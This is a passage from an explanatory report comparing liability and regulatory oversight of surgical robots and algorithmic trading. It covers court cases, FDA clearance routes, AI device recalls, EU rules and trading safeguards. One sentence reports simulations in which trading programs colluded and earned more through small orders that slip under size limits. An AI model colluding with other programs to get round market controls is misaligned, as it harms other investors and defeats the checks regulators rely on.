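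Elish's description fits this case only in part. Blame did fall on the person nearest the machine, but nothing in the court's account suggests that the robot malfunctioned, and the surgeon had real control, since he chose a patient he knew was "not an optimal candidate". He lacked experience, however. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot after 150 to 250 operations. Intuitive's training required only two supervised operations, and the hospital required no more, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. The company and the hospital therefore contributed to the risk, which a jury looking only at the surgeon's choices could easily miss.

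The idea may fit future robots better. In interviews reported in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every patient expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot did the work. Patients also wanted the surgeon to step in if necessary, which a surgeon with 0.6 seconds to react could not do.

In trading, the largest penalties went to firms. The technician who missed one of Knight's servers could easily have become a scapegoat, but the SEC brought its case against the firm. British regulators likewise fined Citigroup. One likely reason is that a trading firm employs the operator and runs the program, so it can't easily defend itself by blaming its own staff. A robot's manufacturer usually employs neither the surgeon nor the nurses, and can gain a great deal by blaming them.

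### Surgeon, hospital or manufacturer?

An injured patient in the United States can generally sue the surgeon for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective product or inadequate warnings. In many states, including Washington, the patient can also sue the hospital for failing to ensure its surgeons are competent. Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices have a strong defence against claims about warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because it can expect the doctor to pass on what matters.

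In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive had to warn the hospital as well as Taylor's surgeon, rejecting the company's argument that warning the surgeon was enough. The state's law requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. The court also reasoned that a hospital decides which surgeons may use a robot, and can't set sensible requirements if it doesn't know the dangers. It compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

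The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It also ruled that strict liability applies to claims about inadequate warnings for such devices, so a patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But it let stand an instruction that the manufacturer, Intuitive, would not be liable if the jury found that the surgeon's own negligence was the overriding cause of the harm.

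Washington's hospital association had sided with Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. The court accepted that, but pointed out that hospitals still decide who may operate. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. Both criticisms come from lawyers at large commercial firms, but the ruling does rest partly on the wording of one state's statute, which limits its reach.

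European patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could matter more than any warning in a dispute like the one over TruDi's AI. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help an investor who sold at a bad price because of somebody else's program.

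Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

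This makes it harder to leave all the blame with a trader or a technician. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move of customers' accounts to a new computer system. The same duty applies to a manager responsible for trading programs. Such fines may make managers more careful, but they do not compensate other investors.

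## What oversight do surgical systems face?

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. In the United States, the main earlier check is the FDA's review of a device before it goes on sale. The amount of evidence from patients the agency asks for depends on the device's risk and whether a similar one is already on the market.

### Three routes to the American market

| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer must show | Evidence from patients |
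|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already legally on sale | The new device has the same purpose and is as safe and effective as the older one | Only if the FDA thinks other tests can't settle the question |
| De novo authorisation | A new type with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective under rules the FDA writes for its type | Often some, in an amount the FDA decides case by case |
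| Premarket approval | High risk, such as a heart valve | The device is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence, without relying on a comparison | Usually at least one clinical trial |

The da Vinci took the 510(k) route in 2000, and most surgical robots since have done the same. Comparing a new robot with an older device spares manufacturers from repeating tests the older device has already passed, but the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence behind that device. A robot that the FDA clears in 2026 may rely on one from 2021, which relied on one from 2016, with no trial anywhere in the chain. The comparison also mostly covers how the machines perform, so engineers can show that two robots hold a needle equally steadily without knowing whether patients live as long after robotic surgery as after open surgery.

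### Ottava

Johnson & Johnson's Ottava has four arms built into the operating table, and the table and arms can move together while the instruments are inside the patient. No robot on sale in the United States was built this way, and the company applied for de novo authorisation. The FDA received the application on 18 December 2025 and granted it on 21 July 2026.

The evidence from patients came from a 30-patient trial called FORTE. Surgeons at six American sites used Ottava for one type of operation, gastric bypass, in which they make a small pouch from the stomach and connect it to the small intestine. According to Johnson & Johnson, the trial had no comparison group and measured safety and performance up to 30 days after surgery.

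The FDA authorised Ottava for gastric bypass and nine other operations, including removal of the gallbladder, spleen, appendix or stomach (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). The argument for including the others is that gastric bypass is demanding, so a robot that can cut, stitch and join bowel in the upper abdomen can probably handle its instruments well enough to remove an appendix. But each operation has its own dangers. Thirty gastric bypasses don't show how often surgeons using Ottava will cut the main bile duct while removing a gallbladder, and 30 gallbladder removals would hardly have shown more, because the injury is so rare.

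The FDA's order (2026) also set binding conditions, called special controls, for Ottava and any later robot of the same type. Some address faults this design might introduce. For example, the manufacturer must test in animals whether moving the table injures the body around the entry holes. It must also show that staff can reach the patient in an emergency, which is less certain when the arms are part of the table. This counts against premise 1, because the reviewers looked for new failure modes before any hospital could buy the robot.

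The conditions are weaker on later patient outcomes. The FDA can require manufacturers of such robots to collect data after launch, but decided that Ottava's existing data made this unnecessary. Johnson & Johnson must send the agency a yearly summary of complaints and adverse events. The order does not require the company to report the number of operations, which is needed to turn those reports into a rate.

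Competitors can now use Ottava as the older device in a 510(k) application for a similar robot. They would have to meet the same special controls, including some clinical testing, so this chain of clearances at least starts with data from patients. Johnson & Johnson is launching Ottava at selected hospitals first, and a separate trial in groin hernia repair is still running. A slow launch gives the company time to find faults, but the FDA's order doesn't require one.

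### A tool or a treatment?

Ottava's label must state that the FDA judged it as a surgical tool and did not evaluate how well it treats the patient's disease. Johnson & Johnson can have the statement changed or removed if it supplies suitable clinical data. Surgeons may use Ottava to remove a stomach, often because of cancer, although the FDA has not assessed whether the cancer is more likely to return. The LACC trial found this kind of harm in cervical cancer only after years of follow-up.

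Manufacturers have long wanted the FDA to treat surgical robots as tools. The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* reports that industry and doctors argued for this at a two-day FDA meeting, where Intuitive proposed its own scheme. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021), lawyers at a firm that specialises in FDA regulation, complained that the agency was moving the other way by clearing new robots only for specific operations, almost as if the robots were treatments "responsible for long term clinical outcomes".

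There is a case for the FDA evaluating only the tool. Surgeons choose the operation, and no one expects a scalpel maker to run a cancer trial. Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer also appears to have been about as harmful with hand-held instruments as with the robot, so a stricter review of the robot alone would have left some of those women at the same risk. But thousands of surgeons changed how they operate because of the da Vinci robot, which doesn't happen with a scalpel. If the FDA doesn't evaluate the operation, someone else has to, and no one has that job under American law.

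The Ottava order is a compromise. The FDA named the operations, a practice Shapiro and Mullen disliked, but said it was making no judgement about the disease, as the industry wanted.

### Recalls of AI devices

If devices reach hospitals with too little testing, more of them should prove faulty soon afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 950 AI devices on the FDA's list. Most such devices analyse medical images, and few are surgical. Sixty had been recalled, in 182 recall events, 43 per cent of which came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. A recall does not always take a device off the market, because the FDA also uses the word for repairs, software fixes and warnings.

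The count of 182 exaggerates the number of separate faults, because the researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault in software shared by five devices would count five times. The 43 per cent is also hard to interpret, because many AI devices were new when the researchers searched the records in November 2024, and a device that had been on sale for ten months could only have had an early recall. The record looks milder when counted by device, since about 97 per cent got through their first year without a recall.

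The researchers then compared devices with and without clinical validation, meaning a published test on patients or patient data. A year later, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) tested nearly the same idea on an overlapping set of devices.

| | Study of 2025 | Study of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
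| Recalls among devices without published clinical evidence, compared with the rest | 2.8 times the odds | 1.39 times the rate |
| Plausible range | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The later result is consistent with no link, but also with one as strong as the earlier study found. Part of the difference between the results probably comes from the 2026 study's statistical model, which pulls weak associations towards zero to guard against false alarms when there are many possible causes and only 43 recalls. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the 2025 numbers. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* nevertheless used them to advise hospital leaders to watch for missing validation.

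Even a strong link would not prove that skipping validation causes recalls. Both studies relied on public information, so a company that tested its device but published nothing would count as having no evidence. In the 2025 study, companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch sooner. Alternatively, listed companies may sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

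Lee and colleagues suggest making clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would help even if the link is weaker than they found, because it would set a deadline for the evidence that the 510(k) route now lets manufacturers leave out.

### Thirty-four years to a draft

The FDA has reviewed surgical robots one at a time since the 1990s, under a law that covers all medical devices. Guidance specific to robots came much later.

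| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A surgeon first uses ROBODOC on a patient |
| 2000 | The FDA clears the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery |
| 2015 | The FDA announces a public workshop on surgical robots and asks for comments |
| Fiscal year 2026 | The FDA still lists its guidance on surgical robots as "under construction" |
| September 2026 | The FDA publishes a draft |
| Fiscal year 2027 | The FDA aims to make the draft final |

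The 2015 date comes from the notice *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), and the next entry comes from the agency's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reported the target for the final version in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by the insurer Medmarc.

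The FDA has issued 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit (Kelly 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It covers delays between the surgeon's hand movements and the instrument's, control of the instrument's position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to narrow the cybersecurity demands and to answer questions about animal tests and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

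Premise 3 looks right on dates alone, but the consequences of the delay in issuing guidance are less clear. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and the agency could already refuse any robot whose maker failed to show it was safe enough. Snapped instrument tips and torn insulation kept injuring patients while the FDA knew about them and was reviewing new models. It is hard to name an injury that earlier guidance would have prevented. The delay probably hurt new companies more than patients, because those companies had to ask the agency what it expected.

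The FDA's draft guidance covers robots that a surgeon steers from a console in the same operating room. It leaves out autonomous robots and remote surgery, in which the console is elsewhere, perhaps in another city, though the FDA thinks some of its advice may apply to them. Remote surgery adds the risk that the connection slows down or drops while an instrument is inside the patient.

In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the FDA invited manufacturers, doctors and patients to a workshop on these two capabilities on 2 and 3 December 2026. The planned topics were quite basic, starting with what to call the different capabilities. Surgeons in several countries already practise remote surgery, so the workshop comes late for that. Autonomous soft-tissue surgery is still experimental, so the FDA has a chance to write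 rules for it before hospitals buy the machines, though it has only asked questions so far.

### Testing software like a junior doctor

The FDA is also considering how to review generative AI, software that produces new text or other output instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Such software can answer the same question differently on different days, so passing a test once proves less than it would for ordinary software. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

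The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One axis has four positions and measures how independently the software acts. The examples below follow the summary by Mondaq (2026).

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing anyone | Scores a patient's risk of future heart disease |
| Informs and directs an action | Strongly urges a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts while a clinician supervises | Starts a set of treatment orders that a doctor oversees |
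| Acts fully autonomously | Prescribes a medicine with no doctor involved |

The other axis is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat is less dangerous than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if the software acts equally independently in both cases. The agency may also treat measurements as riskier than their passive role suggests, because users often can't check them. The same reasoning applies to a navigation device such as TruDi, since a surgeon may have no easy way to tell that the position on the screen is off by 3 mm.

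Testing would have two phases, which the FDA modelled on how hospitals and medical boards assess doctors. First, the software would take the equivalent of board exams, which would test its knowledge, analysis, communication and safety. Then it would do something like supervised practice, such as a "shadow deployment" in which it would run alongside real care while staff ignored its output, and reviewers would compare its answers with what the doctors did. Only some devices would need a prospective trial. According to Mondaq, manufacturers would have to test the finished product, not just the general-purpose AI model inside it.

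Comparing AI devices to doctors is useful, but a doctor who passes an exam will still know most of the answers next month, whereas an AI device can change overnight if another company updates the model it is built on. The FDA is therefore asking how manufacturers should detect such changes and which ones need its permission first.

The most important question in the FDA's request for feedback on generative AI-enabled medical devices is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists regular retests and clinicians' reviews of sampled cases among the possible safeguards. The argument for accepting more uncertainty is that no test before release can cover everything people will ask such a device to do.

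Whether patients benefit depends on how quickly monitoring detects harm. Suppose a device injures one patient in 20. A trial of 30 patients has a 21 per cent chance of recording no injuries (0.95 to the power of 30). If hospitals then use the device on 200 patients a month, about ten are injured each month. A monthly review of every case could expose the problem after ten or 20 injuries, but the agency could take years to find it if it relies on whatever hospitals and manufacturers happen to report. A company can release its device at once and build the monitoring later, so the arrangement is safe only if the FDA can withdraw the device when the data fail to arrive.

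The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new powers from Congress. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. The agency plans to draft advice on generative AI during fiscal 2027, so a commercial robot whose planner writes its own instructions, as SRT-H's does, could one day raise the questions covered in both the paper and the December workshop.

### Europe

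In the European Union, notified bodies rather than a central agency review surgical robots. These are organisations that national authorities have approved to inspect devices. The manufacturer pays a notified body for the review and, if it receives a certificate, can sell the robot throughout the EU. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, every device needs a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer can base it partly on data from an equivalent device, but only under strict conditions. The manufacturer must also keep the evaluation up to date and normally has to plan how it will collect clinical data after launch, or justify not doing so.

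On paper, this requirement is stricter than what the FDA asked of Ottava. But it calls for a plan to collect data rather than a trial, and a manufacturer could track surgical complications for years without learning whether cancer returns more often after robotic surgery than after open surgery.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. Those systems include AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device, if a notified body has to assess the device. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it keep automatic logs. Such logs could help investigators in disputes like the one over TruDi. The EU has postponed these duties, so manufacturers are adding AI to surgical devices before the duties apply. The Medical Device Regulation already covers those devices.

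### Who decides that a surgeon is ready?

Regulators approve machines, but American hospitals decide who may use them, through a process called credentialing. A committee checks a surgeon's training and record, then grants permission for particular operations. Hospitals set their own requirements, and Fred Taylor's case showed that they can differ even within one state.

The FDA set stricter training requirements than usual for Ottava. Johnson & Johnson must write a training programme that covers emergencies and troubleshooting, and may supply the robot only to hospitals that run it and make sure users complete it. After Taylor's case, this is a real improvement, because a hospital can no longer treat the manufacturer's course as optional. But the order sets no minimum number of supervised operations and requires no test of skill in patients. The company also designs the course and earns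 money when more surgeons finish it. According to The Gray Sheet, Intuitive and surgeons disagreed at the FDA meeting about who should lead training. In the Ottava order, the FDA sided with the manufacturer for this type of robot.

A hospital has a similar conflict of interest because it has paid for the robot and needs surgeons to use it. A strict threshold would also be hard for some surgeons to meet. If it takes 150 operations to become confident, as experts testified in Taylor's case, a surgeon who does 30 a year would spend five years operating on patients before reaching that point.

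### Operations and updates that nobody has to check

Once a robot is on sale, the law generally lets an American surgeon use it for operations that the FDA never reviewed. This is often sensible, since doctors improve operations by trying variations. A formal study of a risky new use needs the FDA's permission, and in 2021 the FDA said it knew of allegations that researchers were studying robotic breast removal without that permission. But a surgeon who adopts the operation and doesn't call it research may face no outside review.

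Software changes can also escape review. The manufacturer initially decides whether an update is significant enough to need a new 510(k) application. If it decides not, it usually just records its reasons. Ottava's manufacturer, however, must send the FDA a yearly list of such changes to the device, its label or its training. The agency may therefore learn of a change up to a year after surgeons started using it, and patients have no practical way to find out which version was used.

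## What oversight do trading systems face?

A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot, but no American or European regulator has to approve a trading program before it trades. Instead, regulators require firms and exchanges to test their systems, limit what they can do and stop them when they go wrong. The table lists these safeguards in roughly the sequence they apply to an order.

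| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | Main rules | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A faulty system going live | Regulation SCI (US exchanges, 2014); MiFID II (EU firms, from 2018) | Breakdowns at exchanges in 2012 and 2013; the Flash Crash |
| Pre-trade controls | Orders that are too large, badly priced or repeated | Market access rule (US, 2010); MiFID II | Erroneous orders from 2008 to 2010; the Flash Crash |
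| Kill switch | A program that keeps sending orders | MiFID II | The Flash Crash |
| Price bands | Trades in one share at absurd prices | US pauses from 2010, bands from 2013 | The Flash Crash |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A panic across the whole market | US rule of 1988, revised in 2013 | The crash of October 1987; the Flash Crash |
| Cancellation of trades | Losses from absurd prices | Fixed US thresholds from September 2010 | The Flash Crash |
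| Audit trail | Investigators not knowing who did what | US rule of 2012, in use from 2020 | The Flash Crash |

Most of these rules followed an accident, as expected from premise 3. The market access rule is a partial exception because the SEC proposed it more than three months before the Flash Crash, in response to much smaller errors.

### Testing before release

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required firms to test their trading programs since January 2018. A technical standard called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, sets out the details. A firm must check that its program communicates correctly with each exchange and behaves properly when markets are under stress. Its systems must also cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months. That may not be enough in a crash, since volume rose almost tenfold during the 2010 crash.

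Firms must retest a trading program after any material change. Examples include changes to the program's logic, risk limits or data feeds, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. By that standard, Knight Capital should have retested its old Power Peg function when it moved the step that counted shares.

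The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money meet the British version of these rules. Firms released new programs gradually, often starting with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Their simulations varied much more. Some firms replayed past periods of market stress, while others ran tests that were too simple or covered too few scenarios. Firms that bought programs from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how those programs were developed.

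In the United States, Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires exchanges, clearing houses and other important market operators to test their systems, maintain backups and promptly report serious faults to the SEC. The SEC adopted it in November 2014, after two failures at Nasdaq. In 2012, a software fault disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares, and in August 2013, a failed data feed stopped trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours. The regulation doesn't cover a broker's own order router, like the one that failed at Knight. In 2023, the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

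### Blocking an order

Before the market access rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any prior check. Traders called this "naked" access. The SEC cited an estimate that it made up 38 per cent of American share trading, although one brokerage told the agency the figure could be as low as 10 per cent. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them until afterwards. In September 2009, the brokerage Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a firm that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

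The rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended naked access. A broker must now block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be erroneous. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, the broker must control these limits itself, with few exceptions, and review them at least once a year. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the limits comply with the rule. The SEC did not set the limits, because a sensible maximum for a large bank would be useless at a small broker. But a firm can choose a poor limit, or fail to connect it to the router, and nobody outside may notice until something goes wrong.

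The EU is more specific about the types of control but also leaves the numbers to firms. RTS 6 requires five:

- price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the market
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts
- a limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange
- a limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself before a person has to switch it back on.

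A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, evidently the one that coincided with Citigroup's mistaken sale, led ESMA and national regulators to examine in 2024 how firms apply these controls. ESMA found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed between firms and were not always robust.

Some of ESMA's advice applies directly to what went wrong at Citigroup and Knight. ESMA does not consider a block hard if a trader can override it, even with a colleague's agreement. Traders also must not get around a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. To override a soft block, a trader should have to take a deliberate step, such as typing the order in again. Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings at once. ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders sent for each parent order and stop at the intended total, which Knight's Power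 Peg could no longer do. This check would not have caught Citigroup's whole basket, because its 349 orders were for different shares.

The FCA found that all ten firms in its review had adequate pre-trade controls, but at some of them nobody had recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. In 2018 the FCA had criticised firms' records of their testing, and in 2025 it found gaps again, although firms' annual self-assessments had improved.

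This evidence is encouraging, but ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA started from documents the firms had written about themselves. The sample also excluded banks like Citigroup. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the agency asked two of the ten firms to formally attest that they were making progress. ESMA wants firms to count how often each control is triggered. Those counts could reveal limits set too high to block anything, or soft blocks that appear so often that traders stop reading them.

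If a faulty program gets past these controls, someone has to decide to stop it. RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch that covers every exchange they trade on. The traders responsible for the program and an independent risk team must both watch the trading as it happens. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, or an IT department that lacks the power to challenge a trader.

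### Rules for programs that learn

According to ESMA, neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but the ordinary rules for trading programs still apply to programs that use it. The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list every year. The Act's strict duties for high-risk systems will therefore apply to an AI safety component in a surgical robot but not to a trading program that uses AI.

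ESMA recommends that national regulators check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects a program's decisions, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's programs work. ESMA also warns about a less obvious use of AI, where it only produces a signal to buy or sell and a conventional program sends the orders. Firms should take the AI into account when they set limits for the conventional program.

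The requirement to retest after a material change is the hardest to apply. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component as an example of such a change, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. If a program increased its usual order size by 1 per cent every trading day, the order would double in 70 days, though no single day's change would look important. A program that learns from every trade may never again be exactly the version the firm tested. A firm could avoid this by switching off learning during live trading and testing each new version before release, but the program would then adapt more slowly to market changes.

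The briefing is not binding, and national regulators don't have to explain themselves if they ignore it. Its advice on AI is mostly that firms should apply existing duties carefully. That may be enough to stop a program's wildly wrong order, because a hard block works the same way whatever produced the order. The advice does little about the collusion in Dou and colleagues' simulations, in which programs earned more by placing smaller orders, all of which could pass a size limit.

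### Price bands on single shares

In June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. In 2013 they started replacing these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades outside a set price range.

For most of the day, a large company's share that costs more than $3 can trade only within 5 per cent of its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the share can't trade below $38 or above $42. The band is 10 per cent for most smaller companies. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

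These bands would have prevented investors from selling a $40 share for one cent, as some did in the Flash Crash. But the bands move with the average price, so a share that falls steadily can still lose far more than 5 per cent in an hour. Halts triggered by the bands can also make other securities harder to price, as happened with exchange-traded funds in August 2015.

### Why the market-wide breaker did not trip in 2010

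A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares. American exchanges introduced one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. By 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. During that year's Flash Crash, the index was down about 9.2 per cent at its lowest point, so the circuit breaker did not trigger.

Under the rule at the time, even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m., and the steepest part of the crash came about 15 minutes later. By then, only a 20 per cent fall could have stopped the market.

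In 2013, US exchanges switched their circuit breaker rule to a broader index, the S&P 500, and lowered its thresholds. China's circuit breaker, which lasted only four trading days in January 2016, was similar in principle but had thresholds much closer together.

| Fall from the previous day's close | United States since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No halt | 15 minutes |
| 7% | 15 minutes | Rest of the day |
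| 13% | 15 minutes | |
| 20% | Rest of the day | |

In the American system, the first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 fell by as much as 8.6 per cent in the Flash Crash, so today's rule would have stopped trading for 15 minutes. Market makers would have had time to check whether the prices were real, and many of the worst trades in individual shares might not have happened.

### Do halts calm a market?

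The American circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading for 15 minutes.

| Date in March 2020 | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|
| 9 | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9.5% |
| 16 | 12.0% |
| 18 | 5.2% |

Prices fell further after all four halts, although on 18 March they recovered part of the loss by the close. On all four days, the fall stayed below the 13 per cent that would have triggered another halt. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and calmed trading. The record is consistent with that conclusion, but nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts. Some members of the group had also designed and run the system they were judging.

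In China, the circuit breaker seems to have made things worse. The authorities introduced it after a crash in the summer of 2015. On 4 January 2016, its first day, the index of large companies fell 5 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of trading resuming, the index reached the 7 per cent limit and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in all. Regulators suspended the breaker that night.

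The usual explanation is that traders rush to sell as a halt approaches because they fear being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how it could arise. China's thresholds gave traders a strong reason to rush. Once the index had fallen 5 per cent, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the United States, the market must fall another six points after the first halt to trigger a second, which is only another 15-minute halt.

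Studies of price limits on individual shares have had mixed results. Cho and colleagues found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, a pattern known as the magnet effect, and found weaker evidence of it at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain. The results may differ because a share in Taiwan could not trade beyond its limit until the next day, while a Spanish share went into a short auction and then resumed trading. This explanation fits the contrast between China and the United States, but two studies of individual shares are weak evidence about halts that stop a whole market.

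A halt also can't help much when the price has a good reason to fall. On 20 April 2020, there was so much unwanted oil that the price of an American oil future fell below zero for the first time. Rostin Behnam (2020) reported in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* that it dropped more than $39 a barrel in 20 minutes, even though the exchange's automatic safeguards were triggered. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked better because there were buyers willing to return. In the oil market, anyone still holding the contract when it expired would have had to take delivery of oil while storage was scarce.

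### Cancelled trades and the audit trail

An exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price. In the Flash Crash, the exchanges chose the 60 per cent cut-off for cancelling trades only after the trading was over. A market maker that had bought a share cheaply and resold it at a normal price could not be sure which of the two trades would stand. It had good reason to stop trading, because if the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it no longer had.

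In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades. For an error in a single stock during normal trading hours, an exchange could generally cancel trades at least 10 per cent away from the reference price if the stock cost up to $25, 5 per cent if it cost up to $50, and 3 per cent if it cost more. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30 per cent.

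Knight's failure tested the threshold for cancelling trades less than two years later. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, although prices had moved by more than 10 per cent in 37. Cancelling more trades would have protected more investors who bought at inflated prices, but it would also have rescued Knight at the expense of those who had sold to it in good faith. A strict threshold leaves most of the loss with the firm that made the mistake, which gives it a reason to buy better controls.

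The last safeguard is a single audit trail, which investigators can use after a crash to help prevent the next one. Reconstructing the Flash Crash took months, partly because investigators had to combine records from many firms and exchanges. The SEC proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, and adopted the rule in 2012. Firms didn't start reporting to it until 2020, after long disputes over its cost and the security of the data. It records orders as well as trades in American shares and options, so it can reveal fake orders that a trader cancelled. But it doesn't cover futures, where the Flash Crash began.

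### The fight over Regulation AT

The market access rule does not cover futures either. The CFTC, which regulates them, tried to fill that gap with a proposal called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The agency asked the public for ideas in 2013, after Knight's failure, and its commissioners unanimously issued the proposal in December 2015.

Under the proposal that the CFTC withdrew in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), trading firms, the brokers that handle customers' futures accounts, and exchanges would each have had to apply specified pre-trade controls. A 2016 revision reduced these three layers of controls to two. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, firms would also have had to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up a program, in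 repositories. The agency could have demanded the code without a subpoena, a formal legal order.

Exchanges and trading firms objected to nearly all of this, while two groups that campaign for stricter financial regulation thought the proposal too vague. In June 2020, the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw it. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that it would have locked in a list of controls from 2015, even though futures trading had since grown by more than half and technology had advanced. He also thought exchanges understood the risks better than the agency did. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called access to code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional". He thought self-interest already gave exchanges and firms enough reason to control the risks.

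The replacement's three principles require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and reducing disruptions from electronic trading, to put pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, contributed to this version. It reported in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) that the plan was based on extensive discussions with its members and others in the market. The commissioners adopted the plan 4–1 in December 2020, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020).

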